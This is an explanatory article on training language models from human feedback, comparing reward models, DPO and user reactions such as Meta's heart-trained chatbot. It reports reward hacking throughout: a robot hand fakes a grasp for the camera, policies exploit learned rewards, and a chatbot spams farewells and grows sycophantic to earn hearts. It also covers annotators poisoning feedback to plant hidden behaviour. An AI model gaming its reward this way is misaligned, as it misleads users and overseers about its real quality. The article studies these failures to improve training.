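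With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the tasks' true reward. The Atari results were mixed. On the driving game Enduro, the policy trained on human feedback did better than one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the game's score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. On Qbert, the policy never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 of their own comparisons, which took them less than an hour. Nobody had a reward function for that task.

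Training on a learned reward worked much less well when the predictor stopped receiving new comparisons. Christiano and colleagues trained some predictors only on comparisons from the beginning of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so rallies repeated the same sequence endlessly. A program that knew the true reward made the comparisons in this experiment, so human error can't explain the failure. The early clips showed only part of what mattered in the game, and the policy optimised that part. Christiano and colleagues concluded that the reward model needs new human feedback as the policy learns.

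### The cost of asking people

Language models produce responses on a similar scale. The training run at Meta that Han and colleagues describe had about 10,000 steps, a batch size of 128 and four responses to each prompt. If people had scored every response, at 30 seconds each, the work would have come to

$$10{,}000 \times 128 \times 4 = 5{,}120{,}000 \text{ responses}$$

$$\frac{5{,}120{,}000 \times 30 \text{ seconds}}{3{,}600} \approx 42{,}700 \text{ hours}$$

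That is about 21 years of full-time work for one person. The actual run took one to two days. Nearly 900 people would have had to judge responses without a break to finish in two days.

The calculation assumes that one person judges each response once, and that the batch size counts prompts, which Han and colleagues don't specify. If it counts responses, the total falls to 1.28 million responses and about 10,700 hours. They also give the number of steps only to the nearest order of magnitude.

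Thirty seconds is also an assumption, and may be too low for long texts. In OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), annotators took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it. Finding the best of four responses takes three comparisons, so at that pace each prompt would take seven minutes and the whole run about 149,000 hours. Most chatbot prompts are shorter than a passage from a book, so the true figure is probably between the two estimates.

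These totals apply to having people do the reward model's work in this particular kind of training, not to direct training in general. DPO can run on a stored set of pairs without any new judgments, and Cursor's users provide judgments as they work. A reward model also needs human labour. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that annotators spent thousands of hours on the training set for OpenAI's system for summarising Reddit posts. The argument from scale is strongest when a policy has to learn from millions of its own new responses and no users are available to react to them.

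### Fresh responses and noisy labels

Supporters also expect a reward model to improve training because it can score the policy's own responses. A stored preference pair often compares two responses from another model, and the policy being trained might never generate either of them.

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, tested this at Google with the human comparisons from OpenAI's summarisation project. Their training method takes a better and a worse summary of the same post and raises the probability of the better one until it exceeds the other by a set margin. The direct version used the pairs that people had judged. In the other versions, the fine-tuned model wrote eight new summaries of each post, and a second model trained on the same human comparisons sorted them into better and worse. It was either a reward model, which scored one summary at a time, or a ranking model,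 which read two summaries together and picked the better one.

| Training pairs | Average length in words | Wins against human-written summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 23.6 | 45.0% |
| Pairs that people judged | 41.0 | 82.9% |
| New summaries, sorted by the reward model | 38.4 | 82.4% |
| New summaries, sorted by the ranking model | 38.0 | 86.2% |

The reward model brought no clear gain over direct training. The version trained with the ranking model did better, but the ranking model was also used to judge the wins in the last column, which gave that version an advantage. Zhao and colleagues asked people to evaluate some of the versions that used new summaries, but not the direct one. The clearest difference was in stability. During direct training, the summaries kept getting longer and never settled, which the researchers attribute to the unfamiliar summaries in the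 human data. The 82.9% for direct training comes from its best saved version, which they needed the ranking model to find.

Training on fresh responses requires some way to judge them. A reward model can do this, people can do it at the cost worked out above, and a rule such as Cursor's can do it when users react to every output. Careful handling of old data can't replace these judgments, because the old data contain no judgments of the fresh responses.

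Averaging several annotators' labels removes some of the noise. In OpenAI's summarisation project, two annotators agreed on 72% of comparisons. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority view of three annotators, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If annotators' disagreements with the researchers had been independent and equally likely on every pair, the majority would have reached about 81%. Some of the disagreement was therefore shared between annotators or concentrated on difficult pairs, and extra votes do less to remove it.

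Three votes cost three times as much as one, so the researchers usually collected one judgment per comparison and relied on training to average over many similar pairs. Reward-model training and DPO both do this averaging. Christiano and colleagues also guarded against mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of a choice then stays between 5% and 95%, so one mistaken click can't push two scores very far apart. A developer could put the same correction into DPO, so reducing noise requires enough labels and a suitable loss, but not a separate reward model.

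### Curating the data and testing the signal

COACH changes the policy after every signal, including mistaken and malicious ones. If developers store the feedback first, they have time to check it for problems. Casper and colleagues describe how an annotator could plant a hidden behaviour in the model by favouring harmful answers whenever a certain phrase appears. They also warn that companies may save money by taking feedback from product users, and that this feedback can be biased or deliberately poisoned.

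Curation has had modest results in practice. Stiennon and colleagues found that removing judgments generally made their reward model less accurate, even when annotators had been unsure about those judgments. At Meta, P[Love] gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users seldom put a heart on a refusal. Han and colleagues tried to filter out the examples that caused this, but filtering barely helped, so they kept the data and relied on a separate safety reward.

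Developers can do all of this filtering without a reward model. They can clean a set of DPO pairs in the same way, and Cursor's engineers corrected their treatment of invalid tool calls by changing a rule. A learned predictor can, however, help decide which judgments to collect next. Christiano and colleagues trained three predictors on different samples of the data and showed people the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most, but on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

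The argument from testing is stronger, because developers can test a reward model before any policy trains on it. Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether their larger reward model scored the edited versions higher. It did for 82.8% of them, close to the 84.1% that a separate group of people preferred. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the reward model scored the correct version higher 97.2% of the time. They also found that the reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the shorter version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Developers who know about such a bias can correct for it before it affects the policy.

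Han and colleagues tested P[Love] on 5,000 conversations that took place after those in its training data. Given one response that had received a heart and one that hadn't, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. They then used it to compare ten versions of Meta's chatbot model, averaging its scores for each version's answers to the same 10,000 prompts. These averages correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of heart reactions when real users tried each version. Meta could therefore reject a version that was likely to receive fewer hearts without releasing it.

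However, the developers hadn't trained any of those ten versions directly to earn hearts. A predictor that ranks ordinary models well may fail on a policy that has learned to exploit it. Stiennon and colleagues saw this when they optimised policies very strongly against an early reward model. Eventually, the summaries it scored higher tended to be the ones people liked less. Developers therefore need to repeat the tests on responses from the newly trained policy.

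A developer can also use a reward model only for testing. Zhao and colleagues did something close to this when they trained directly on human pairs and used the ranking model to choose which version to keep. Human evaluators or a limited trial can test the finished policy without a learned scorer, but to find faults in a learned training signal before a policy trains on it, developers must be able to query that signal. Interconnects' *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models* calls on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to give outside researchers this kind of access, because reward models influence what millions of users read.

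### Can a reward model know more than its labels?

One objection is that a reward model learns what people want from their judgments, so it can't contain more information about their wishes than those judgments do. If so, putting it between the feedback and the policy can only lose information.

If annotators never compared a formal answer with a casual one, their labels don't directly record which they would have chosen. But training the policy requires scoring responses that nobody has judged, and any such score is an inference. A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, so it can already detect differences in topic, tone or accuracy to some extent. It only has to learn from the labels which differences matter to people.

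Stiennon and colleagues' results show how much this inference can add. Doubling the number of comparisons raised their reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8, because the larger model generalised better from the same labels. Although the reward model was trained only on comparisons of Reddit summaries, it also agreed with annotators on 66.5% of pairs of news summaries, almost as often as the annotators agreed with each other (66.9%).

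DPO also generalises. In the earlier three-answer example, the toy policy raised the unjudged answer C because it had no access to the answer's text. A reward model with that access could give C a low score for repeating B's mistake. But a real language model trained with DPO can also use what it has learned about text, so the choice is between two ways of generalising from the same labels. A separate reward model has the practical advantage that it can score millions of new responses during training, though the Pong experiment shows that those scores can be badly wrong.

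Better generalisation can't make up for what the judges couldn't see. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trained a robotic hand to grasp an object while watching flat images of the scene. The hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, because from that angle it seemed to be holding the object.

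## The case for combining user feedback with other rewards

Annotators have to guess what the user wanted, while users can't always spot a confidently stated mistake and seldom reward a refusal. Supporters of combining signals therefore want to use user reactions as one of several rewards.

Evidence from chat logs also suggests that user feedback is a weak training signal by itself. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) draws on users' follow-up messages in two large collections of chatbot conversations. Training a model on what users said was wrong, as well as on whether they were pleased, improved its answers to short test questions but not to the longer, harder requests in WildBench.

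Two teams at Meta have described in detail systems that combine user feedback with other rewards. Both train reward models to predict users' reactions, so neither trains the policy on raw feedback. They differ on how much influence these reward models should have.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to learn from, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They checked the link by comparing new users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were still active in the second week. When the share of replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying (the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving) were 8% higher, after adjusting for factors such as how many prompts the person sent. For someone with an even chance of staying, that means a chance of about 52%. The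 same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds of staying, and the same increase in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are only correlations, and people who already like the chatbot are probably more inclined both to send hearts and to return.

Users put a heart on about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages, so a classifier trained on a plain sample could be right about 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. The team therefore built a dataset of 1 million examples in which 10% had hearts. Each example contains up to ten earlier turns, the latest prompt, the reply and the label. Raising the share of hearts from 0.1% to 10% multiplies the odds of a heart by 111, so P[Love]'s outputs greatly overestimate the real chance of a heart. They can still rank replies, because multiplying all the odds by the same number doesn't change their order.

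Han and colleagues also tested whether a reward model could learn to compare responses from labels on single responses. They took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, kept one random response from each pair, and labeled it 1 if annotators had preferred it and 0 if they hadn't. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred response than a Bradley–Terry model trained on the full pairs. However, annotators had judged every response in that dataset, whereas most of the 0 labels in P[Love]'s training data come from people who didn't react.

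The policy, a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, trained on three tasks at the same time.

| Task | What the reward model learned from | Prompts | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Annotators' preference pairs | Instructions and reasoning problems from annotators and users | 0.7 |
| Safety | Annotators' preference pairs on harmful requests | Attempts to provoke unsafe answers | 0.3 |
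| Love | Users' hearts | Users' prompts | 0, 0.1 or 0.3 |

For each prompt, the policy generated four responses, the reward model for that task scored them, and the policy trained to imitate the highest-scoring one. The researchers did three runs with the usual KL penalty, changing only the weight on P[Love]. P[Love] made up about 9% of the total weight in the middle run and 23% in the strongest.

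The method is a variant of a framework that Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) present in *The Perfect Blend*, also from Meta. In that framework, the weights apply to the updates from each task:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_{l} \rho_l\, g_l(\theta)$$

Here g_l is the change to the policy's parameters θ that would improve task l, ρ_l is the task's weight, and α is the learning rate. Most earlier systems blended the scores into one reward and applied it to every prompt. Xu and colleagues object that a blend of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness may suit ordinary requests but produce risky answers to dangerous ones. Suppose someone asks how to build a bomb. Instructions might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, while a refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness. The blend would then favor the instructions, 0.81 to 0.19. With separate tasks,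 only the safety reward model scores answers to that prompt. The tasks can still interfere with one another, because all three change the same parameters.

Paid annotators supplied the likes and dislikes in Xu and colleagues' own experiments. Han and colleagues used real users' hearts, but training without a model to predict those hearts would have been hard. If users had seen all of the roughly 5 million responses in one training run, they would have put hearts on only about 5,000. Users also normally see one reply to each message, so their reactions can't show which of four possible replies was best.

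### Gains in hearts and losses elsewhere

Meta then randomly assigned users of its chatbot to one of the three versions. Each version answered at least 1 million prompts. The helpfulness and safety figures below come from separate tests on fixed sets of prompts.

| Measure | P[Love] weight 0 | P[Love] weight 0.1 | P[Love] weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
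| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% rise from a base of 0.1% means 28 more hearts for every 100,000 replies. Han and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals run from about 19% to 37% for the strongest version's 28% rise, and from 0.7% to 19% for the middle version's 9.7% rise. The uncertainty is probably larger than this, because their calculation treats every prompt as independent, while one enthusiastic user may send many hearts. The 28% rise is still convincing, but the 9.7% rise is less certain.

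The paper reports the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages don't mean much, because only the differences between Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful, and these are 0.07 and 0.25. If the reward model's scores are well calibrated, the logistic function suggests that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer roughly 52% of the time against the middle version and 56% against the strongest. Safety violations rose by a similar amount in both versions. The paper's introduction claims gains of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is too generous to the strongest version.

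P[Love]'s 0.95 correlation with real hearts was measured on ten models that hadn't been trained on it. In the two versions that were trained on it, the average P[Love] score rose by 18% and 33%, in both cases more than the rate of hearts did. The gaps are within the margin of error, but they are in the direction we would expect if the policy had begun to exploit mistakes in P[Love].

The most visible change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, though their length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. P[Love] was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style. Users' hearts added to the annotators' judgments by showing that people like warmth in personal conversations, but this is a small part of what makes a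 chatbot good.

The strongest version also overused endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often put a heart on the last message of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one in the training data. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. When another user typed gibberish, it repeatedly said goodbye. Both versions trained on P[Love] asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

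These farewells probably explain little of the 28% rise. "Bye" appeared in about 2% more of the replies, and if each was twice as likely to get a heart, the overall rate would rise by only about 2%. Most of the gain must have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone. Farewells are easy to count, but it is harder to tell whether a warmer reply is better for the user or just more likely to get a heart.

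### Using reactions to select training examples

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) takes a more cautious approach. It trains the models behind AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, mainly for entertainment and social connection. The main reward comes from annotators, who compare pairs of replies by how engaging they are. Nie and colleagues found user signals noisy even after extensive filtering, whereas they could control the quality and mix of annotators' comparisons. For example, they filter out pairs that differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't learn to score those features.

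Each new version goes through the same cycle:

1. The team samples recent conversations and filters them for privacy and safety. No single character can supply more than 3% of the sample.
2. Annotators compare replies, and a Bradley–Terry reward model learns from their choices. Smaller user signal models learn to predict users' reactions.
3. Candidate language models write several replies to each prompt. The highest-scoring reply joins the training set if its score is above a threshold. This step is called rejection sampling.
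4. The policy learns to imitate the selected replies, trains with DPO on a small set of pairs, and then goes through reinforcement learning with the annotators' reward model.
5. A random group of users tries the new version for a week while another group keeps the old one.

The team trained models of five user signals: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. It ended up using only the continuation and thumbs-up models, and only as extra scores for ranking replies in the third step. Nie and colleagues give four reasons for not using user signal models directly in reinforcement learning.

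One problem with user feedback is that it can come late. Users seldom press thumbs-up on a clarifying question, but they may on the answer that follows. A reward model trained on thumbs-up therefore scores long answers above clarifying questions, even when the question made the later answer possible. Cursor's Composer had the opposite problem, because its reward let it safely avoid risky edits by asking questions.

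Ending bias is users' tendency to react when a conversation is closing, often to a reply full of thanks and good wishes. Nie and colleagues link this to sycophancy in ChatGPT, and it also matches the farewells Han and colleagues saw.

Label ratios are uneven because users react much more often in some kinds of conversation than in others. A user signal model can make good predictions by recognising a romantic role-play or a request for an image, without assessing the reply.

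The remaining reason is confounding context, meaning that the models rely too much on how satisfied the user seemed in earlier turns. Someone who has been enjoying a conversation may give a thumbs-up to an ordinary reply.

Uneven ratios and confounding context also make P[Love]'s 85% accuracy less impressive, because the replies with and without hearts came from different conversations. Some of that accuracy may come from recognising friendly conversations, which doesn't help it choose among four replies to the same message. This objection applies less to the 0.95 correlation, because all ten models answered the same prompts.

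Rejection sampling limits how far the policy can exploit such errors. Suppose 1% of a model's replies are farewells, and a faulty score always ranks a farewell highest. The best of four replies will be a farewell whenever at least one of the four is, which happens with probability

$$1 - 0.99^4 \approx 3.9\%$$

If the policy learned to match the selected replies exactly, a second round of selection would raise the figure to about 15% and a third to 47%. The protection therefore depends on selecting only occasionally. Han and colleagues also picked the best of four replies, but repeated this with an updated policy throughout training. Nie and colleagues rebuild their selected dataset once for each version, use user signals for only part of the ranking, and test the result on real users before the next cycle. Errors can still accumulate across versions, but more slowly.

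Nie and colleagues measured engagement breadth, the average share of periods in the test week when a user was active, and engagement depth, the average amount of activity among people who used the product at all. Both measures rose by more than chance would easily explain in four of the eight versions that followed the public launch in July 2024. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

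However, these gains can't be credited to user signals, because the team doesn't report a version trained without them and some of the improvement came from new features. Letting characters make images on request, for instance, raised breadth by 1.7%. The four reasons are also observations about the user signal models, not results from a controlled comparison between selecting examples and training directly on the signals. The decision partly reflected the failure of version 12. Nie and colleagues say using user signals well in reinforcement learning is still an open question.

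In a small study, the models for continuing and for thumbs-up agreed closely with the annotators' reward model. This agreement makes them safer to use, but also means they probably add little. User feedback can add the most where it disagrees with annotators, but a developer then has to decide whether users noticed something annotators missed or the signal is biased, and neither team offers a general way to tell.

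### Choosing the weights

A developer who combines several rewards has to decide how much each should count. Han and colleagues tried three weights on P[Love] and judged 0.1 the best balance. *SAW* (2026) reports that most developers keep the weights fixed throughout training, even though a policy learns some objectives faster than others. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) found that changing the weights during training produced better trade-offs. This can improve results on every objective, but the developer still has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for more hearts.

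In systems that add up scores, a weight's effect also depends on the scale of the reward. Suppose helpfulness scores typically differ by 1 between responses to a prompt, and P[Love] scores differ by 0.01. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, those differences contribute 0.7 and 0.003 to the total, so hearts hardly count. *JudgePanel* (2026), which trains a language model to evaluate other models' answers, uses a method that puts rewards on the same scale before weighting them:

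$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \mathrm{mean}(R_k)}{\mathrm{std}(R_k)}, \qquad A = \sum_k w_k A_k$$

R_k is a response's score on reward k, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group of responses to the same prompt. A weight of 0.3 then applies to differences of a typical size for that reward. Han and colleagues chose the best of four responses, which mostly avoids the problem because the choice depends only on how the responses rank.

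Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos that people see, have faced the same decision for longer. Many rank items by a weighted sum of predicted clicks, likes and other behaviours. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, note that employees usually set the weights using live tests, surveys and their own judgment. In a simplified model, they prove that the best weight on behaviour j for users is

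$$w_j \propto \frac{\mathrm{VF}_j}{\Sigma_{jj}}$$

VF_j, the behaviour's value-faithfulness, is how much more likely a user is to show the behaviour for an item they truly value than for a worse one. Σ_jj is the variance of the system's prediction of that behaviour. Suppose a heart has a faithfulness of 0.8 and a variance of 4, while continuing a conversation has a faithfulness of 0.3 and a variance of 0.5. The ratios of faithfulness to variance are 0.2 and 0.6, so continuing should get three times the weight of a heart, even though a heart is a better sign of value. Rare signals often have a high variance because there is less data on them.

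Faithfulness is hard to measure. Milli and colleagues tested their formula on about 70 million links shared on Facebook by assuming that a heart indicates one unit of value and judging other reactions by their correlation with hearts. The resulting weights led to less misinformation in recommendations than Facebook's weights, which counted every emoji reaction, including the angry face, five times as much as a thumbs-up. But a developer deciding how much weight to give hearts can't assume that hearts measure value.

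Their model's account of manipulation also doesn't fit chatbots. In it, two content producers put equal effort into attracting reactions, so their efforts cancel out and the better item is as likely to rank first as it would be if neither tried. A chatbot has no competitor replying to the same user, so nothing offsets the heart reactions it gains by saying goodbye.

A developer can also replace some weights with minimum standards. Han and colleagues suggest training on P[Love] only when the helpfulness score is high, which should allow a farewell when the user is leaving but not at the start of a conversation. Xu and colleagues' framework similarly gives no reward to a response that fails a required check, such as answering a mathematics problem correctly. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* applies the idea to preference pairs by maximising one objective while keeping the others above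 set levels. With a minimum, a high score for charm can't make up for a wrong answer. But the developer still has to choose the level, and a response with a fault that the check misses can still earn a reward.

### What a higher reaction rate shows

The 28% rise shows that training a policy on hearts predicted by P[Love] also increased real hearts, but not that users were better off. More than 99.8% of the strongest version's replies still received no heart, and the annotators' reward model rated its answers less helpful. Han and colleagues measured hearts in their live test, and they acknowledge that behaviour such as repeated farewells may please users briefly but reduce longer-term use.

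The earlier link between hearts and retention provides little reassurance, because the rise from 0.1% to 0.128% is only 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, and a 10-point rise increased the odds of staying by 8%, a rise this small would increase them by only about 0.02%. The warmer tone could have helped or hurt retention in other ways, but the number of hearts doesn't measure that.

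CharacterFlywheel's engagement measures more closely reflect what people do over time, but people may keep chatting because a character flatters them or they find it hard to stop. Milli and colleagues define an item's value as what a user would think of it on reflection, and suggest that platforms measure this with surveys. A chatbot developer could ask people some time after a conversation whether it had helped, and give hearts more weight only if the hearts predicted the answers.

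## Does a reward model add or lose information?

The *data processing inequality*, a result in information theory, states that processing data can't add information about its source. This gives a formal basis to the objection that a reward model can't contain more information than its labels. Yet Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that two-stage training, which fits a reward model and then trains the policy on its scores, has repeatedly beaten direct training on a fixed dataset.

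Training directly on human comparisons with DPO and training against a learned reward model can provably produce exactly the same policy. DPO uses the reward model's loss function, with the policy's implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. If the policy can represent exactly the same reward functions as the reward model, both methods minimize the same loss over the same set of functions and find the same one. Training the policy against that function then produces the policy that DPO finds directly. This holds for any number of comparisons, however poorly they cover the possible responses, as long as each stage of training finds the exact optimum and the policy can represent the solution.

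With unlimited data, full coverage and models that can represent anything, both methods also find the policy that best fits people's true preferences. If their results differ in practice, at least one condition must not have been met. One model may be unable to represent something the other can, one may be harder to learn from limited data, or training may stop short of the optimum.

### How much data each method needs

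Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, calculated how far each method falls short of the highest possible reward when it has n comparisons. Their setting is much simpler than a language model. People choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, and the true reward lies between 0 and 1 and is a weighted sum of d_R known features of the prompt and response. The policy gives each response a probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of d_P features. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the features, the shortfalls are roughly

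$$\text{Reward model: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} + \beta K \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n} + \beta K$$

The first term in each formula is the error from limited data. The second is the performance lost because the KL penalty keeps the policy from the best behaviour. K is the KL divergence between the best possible policy and the starting model. The table gives the first term for a reward with 100 features and a β of 0.1.

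| Comparisons | Reward model | DPO, 100 policy features | DPO, 400 policy features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 40,000 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| 160,000 | 0.025 | 0.006 | 0.025 |

DPO's error shrinks faster than the reward model's as data accumulate, so DPO eventually has the lower error. If the policy needs four times as many features as the reward, DPO needs 16 times as many comparisons to catch up.

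The KL coefficient β also affects the two methods differently. With a reward model, β affects only the error caused by the penalty, so in this theory a developer could set it to zero. In practice, developers keep the penalty because reward models are unreliable on unfamiliar responses, a problem that the omitted coverage factor partly represents. With DPO, halving β halves the error caused by the penalty but doubles the error from limited data. The best compromise is to set β to about √(d_P/n), which makes DPO's error about √(d_P/n) too. The two methods' errors then differ only because of the number of features, so a policy with four times as many features as the reward has twice the error.

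The advantage can reverse if the true reward isn't a weighted sum of the reward model's features. If the closest such sum is wrong by up to ε, two-stage training can lose up to another 2ε, and more data won't remove that loss. DPO can reduce the corresponding error by lowering β as the dataset grows.

Nika and colleagues suggest that reward models do better when there are fewer comparisons than features, which they consider usual for language models. But in that case both formulas give more than 1 at any ordinary β, and no policy can fall short by more than 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The formulas are therefore little help in judging which method is better for a model with billions of parameters, though they do show why it matters whether the reward is simpler than the policy.

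### A simple reward can need a complicated policy

Suppose people care only about whether an answer ends with an example. The reward is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The starting model opens half its answers with a definition and half with a story. It ends with an example in 10% of the answers that open with a definition and 60% of those that open with a story.

The opening has no effect on the reward, but the best policy still has to change how often it uses each one. Its probability for an opening is

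$$\pi^*(\text{opening}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{opening}) \times \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(r/\beta)\big]$$

where the average is over the endings that the starting model would write after that opening. With β at 1, the average is 0.9 + 0.1 × 2.72 ≈ 1.17 for a definition and 0.4 + 0.6 × 2.72 ≈ 2.03 for a story. The best policy therefore opens with a story about 63% of the time. With a thousand possible openings, the reward would still be one rule, but the policy would need a thousand adjustments, each depending on the starting model's habits.

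Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, show that this complication arises for any model that writes one token at a time. A reward model only has to judge the finished response, while DPO has to learn how every token affects the likely reward of what follows. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze. Judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy has to know which way to turn at every point to find one.

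They call this difference a generation-verification gap. It doesn't contradict their proof, because the same neural network can represent both a simple rule and the complicated policy it implies. They hypothesize that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones. If so, fitting a reward model would find a simple rule that explains people's choices, and reinforcement learning would derive the complicated policy from that rule. DPO would have to learn the policy from the comparisons alone.

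### Testing explanations on summaries

Swamy and colleagues tested this hypothesis and five others using OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries. They trained Pythia models, a family of open research models, with between 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. The reward model began from the same fine-tuned model as the policy, learned from the same comparisons and had one extra layer. To keep the training method the same as well, they used DPO in both arms:

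- *Offline DPO* trained on the pairs that people had judged.
- *Online DPO* had the policy write 25 summaries of each post. The reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained on that pair.

GPT-4o then judged the finished policies' summaries. Online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than offline DPO's, and the gap stayed about the same when the researchers used less of the human data. Online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human judgments. The table gives the main evidence against five explanations for the gap.

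| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Fresh responses supply new information | The reward model labels them, and it learned from the same human comparisons |
| Offline DPO fails to keep the policy close enough to the starting model | In earlier work, adding a separate KL penalty didn't fully close the gap |
| Extra fresh responses make the best policy easier to find | Nearly tripling the number of fresh pairs barely changed the win rate |
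| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online DPO still improved the offline DPO policy when every comparison involved one model's summaries |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses | They were already more accurate on familiar ones, so this can't be the root cause |

The argument against the first explanation is weaker than it looks. Fresh responses contain no new human judgments, but a policy trained on old pairs may not have learned everything those pairs imply about its current responses. A reward model trained on the same pairs could still correct this by labelling those responses.

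Under the generation-verification hypothesis, the reward model's advantage should disappear when the policy is no more complicated than the reward. Two experiments tested this. In the first, the summaries were only two words long, so generating them required little planning. Online DPO improved on offline DPO by about 1% at most. The second experiment replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that counts the words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference summary. A model that could predict this score exactly would have to know the reference summary, and so could write it out. Online DPO brought no improvement in this experiment.

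These results fit the hypothesis, but other explanations are possible. The 25 candidates probably vary less when summaries are only two words long, so the best and worst may hardly differ. With ROUGE-L, a reward model has no access to the reference summary of a new post, so its scores may have been too poor to help any policy.

Another test suggests that the reward model had an advantage partly because the human data was old. People had compared summaries from many models, most of them unlike the policy in training. When GPT-4o instead compared pairs written by the fine-tuned starting model, one round of online DPO from that model did only about as well as offline DPO. The generation-verification hypothesis predicts an advantage here too, since the task was no simpler. The advantage appeared only in a second round, when the offline DPO policy wrote new summaries for the reward model to label.

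### When one of the models is too weak

Shi and colleagues compared the methods with unlimited data but models of limited capacity. They measured success by the penalised objective, since both methods are designed to maximise it, whereas Nika and colleagues measured only the reward.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the best behaviour | Both methods find it | DPO does at least as well |
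| Policy can't | The reward model does at least as well | Either may do better |

If only the policy is too weak, the two-stage method learns the true reward and then finds the best policy available. DPO chooses the policy that best predicts people's comparisons, which may not be the one that earns the most reward. Collecting fresh human comparisons of the policy's current responses doesn't always fix this. If only the reward model is too weak, the two-stage method passes the reward model's mistakes on to the policy, while DPO avoids them.

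The remaining case, where both models are too weak, is the most realistic. If they can represent exactly the same reward functions, the two methods perform equally well. Online DPO can then beat both, but in this theory it requires collecting people's preferences between the policy's new responses. Swamy and colleagues use the same name for training on the preferences of a reward model, which is itself trained on old human feedback.

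Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, using an existing model of harmlessness as a stand-in for human judgment. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. The two-stage method did better with the weak policy and a perfect reward model. Online DPO did better with the weak reward model and a full policy, and also when both were weak. Online DPO learned directly from the stand-in's preferences, so its wins show that this works better than learning from a poor approximation of them. A developer with only a stored dataset can't collect new preferences in this way.

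These experiments are small, but Shi and colleagues also point to larger ones. Ivison and colleagues found that two-stage training could beat DPO on the Tulu 2 models when the reward model was good. In an experiment in the original DPO paper, DPO beat PPO, and Shi and colleagues attribute that result to a weak reward model. Their reading of these existing results is plausible, but it is not a test of the theory at scale.

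A reward model can be smaller than the policy and still be strong enough. OpenAI trained its 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. Swamy and colleagues used reward models of several sizes to pick the best of a set of summaries, and found that one much smaller than the policy did nearly as well as one as large as the policy. This is some evidence that a reward function for summaries is simpler than a policy for writing them.

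### Limited and noisy comparisons

The methods can also perform differently when there is less data than the theory assumes. Shi and colleagues built a task with two-token responses in which the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, the error in the reward model's estimates is at most about (k log d)/n, while DPO's is about d/n. If 10 of 1,000 features are relevant, k log d is about 69, so the reward model needs roughly one-fourteenth as many comparisons as DPO, ignoring constants. DPO can't benefit in the same way because the best policy also depends on what the starting model tends to write next, and that involves the other features.

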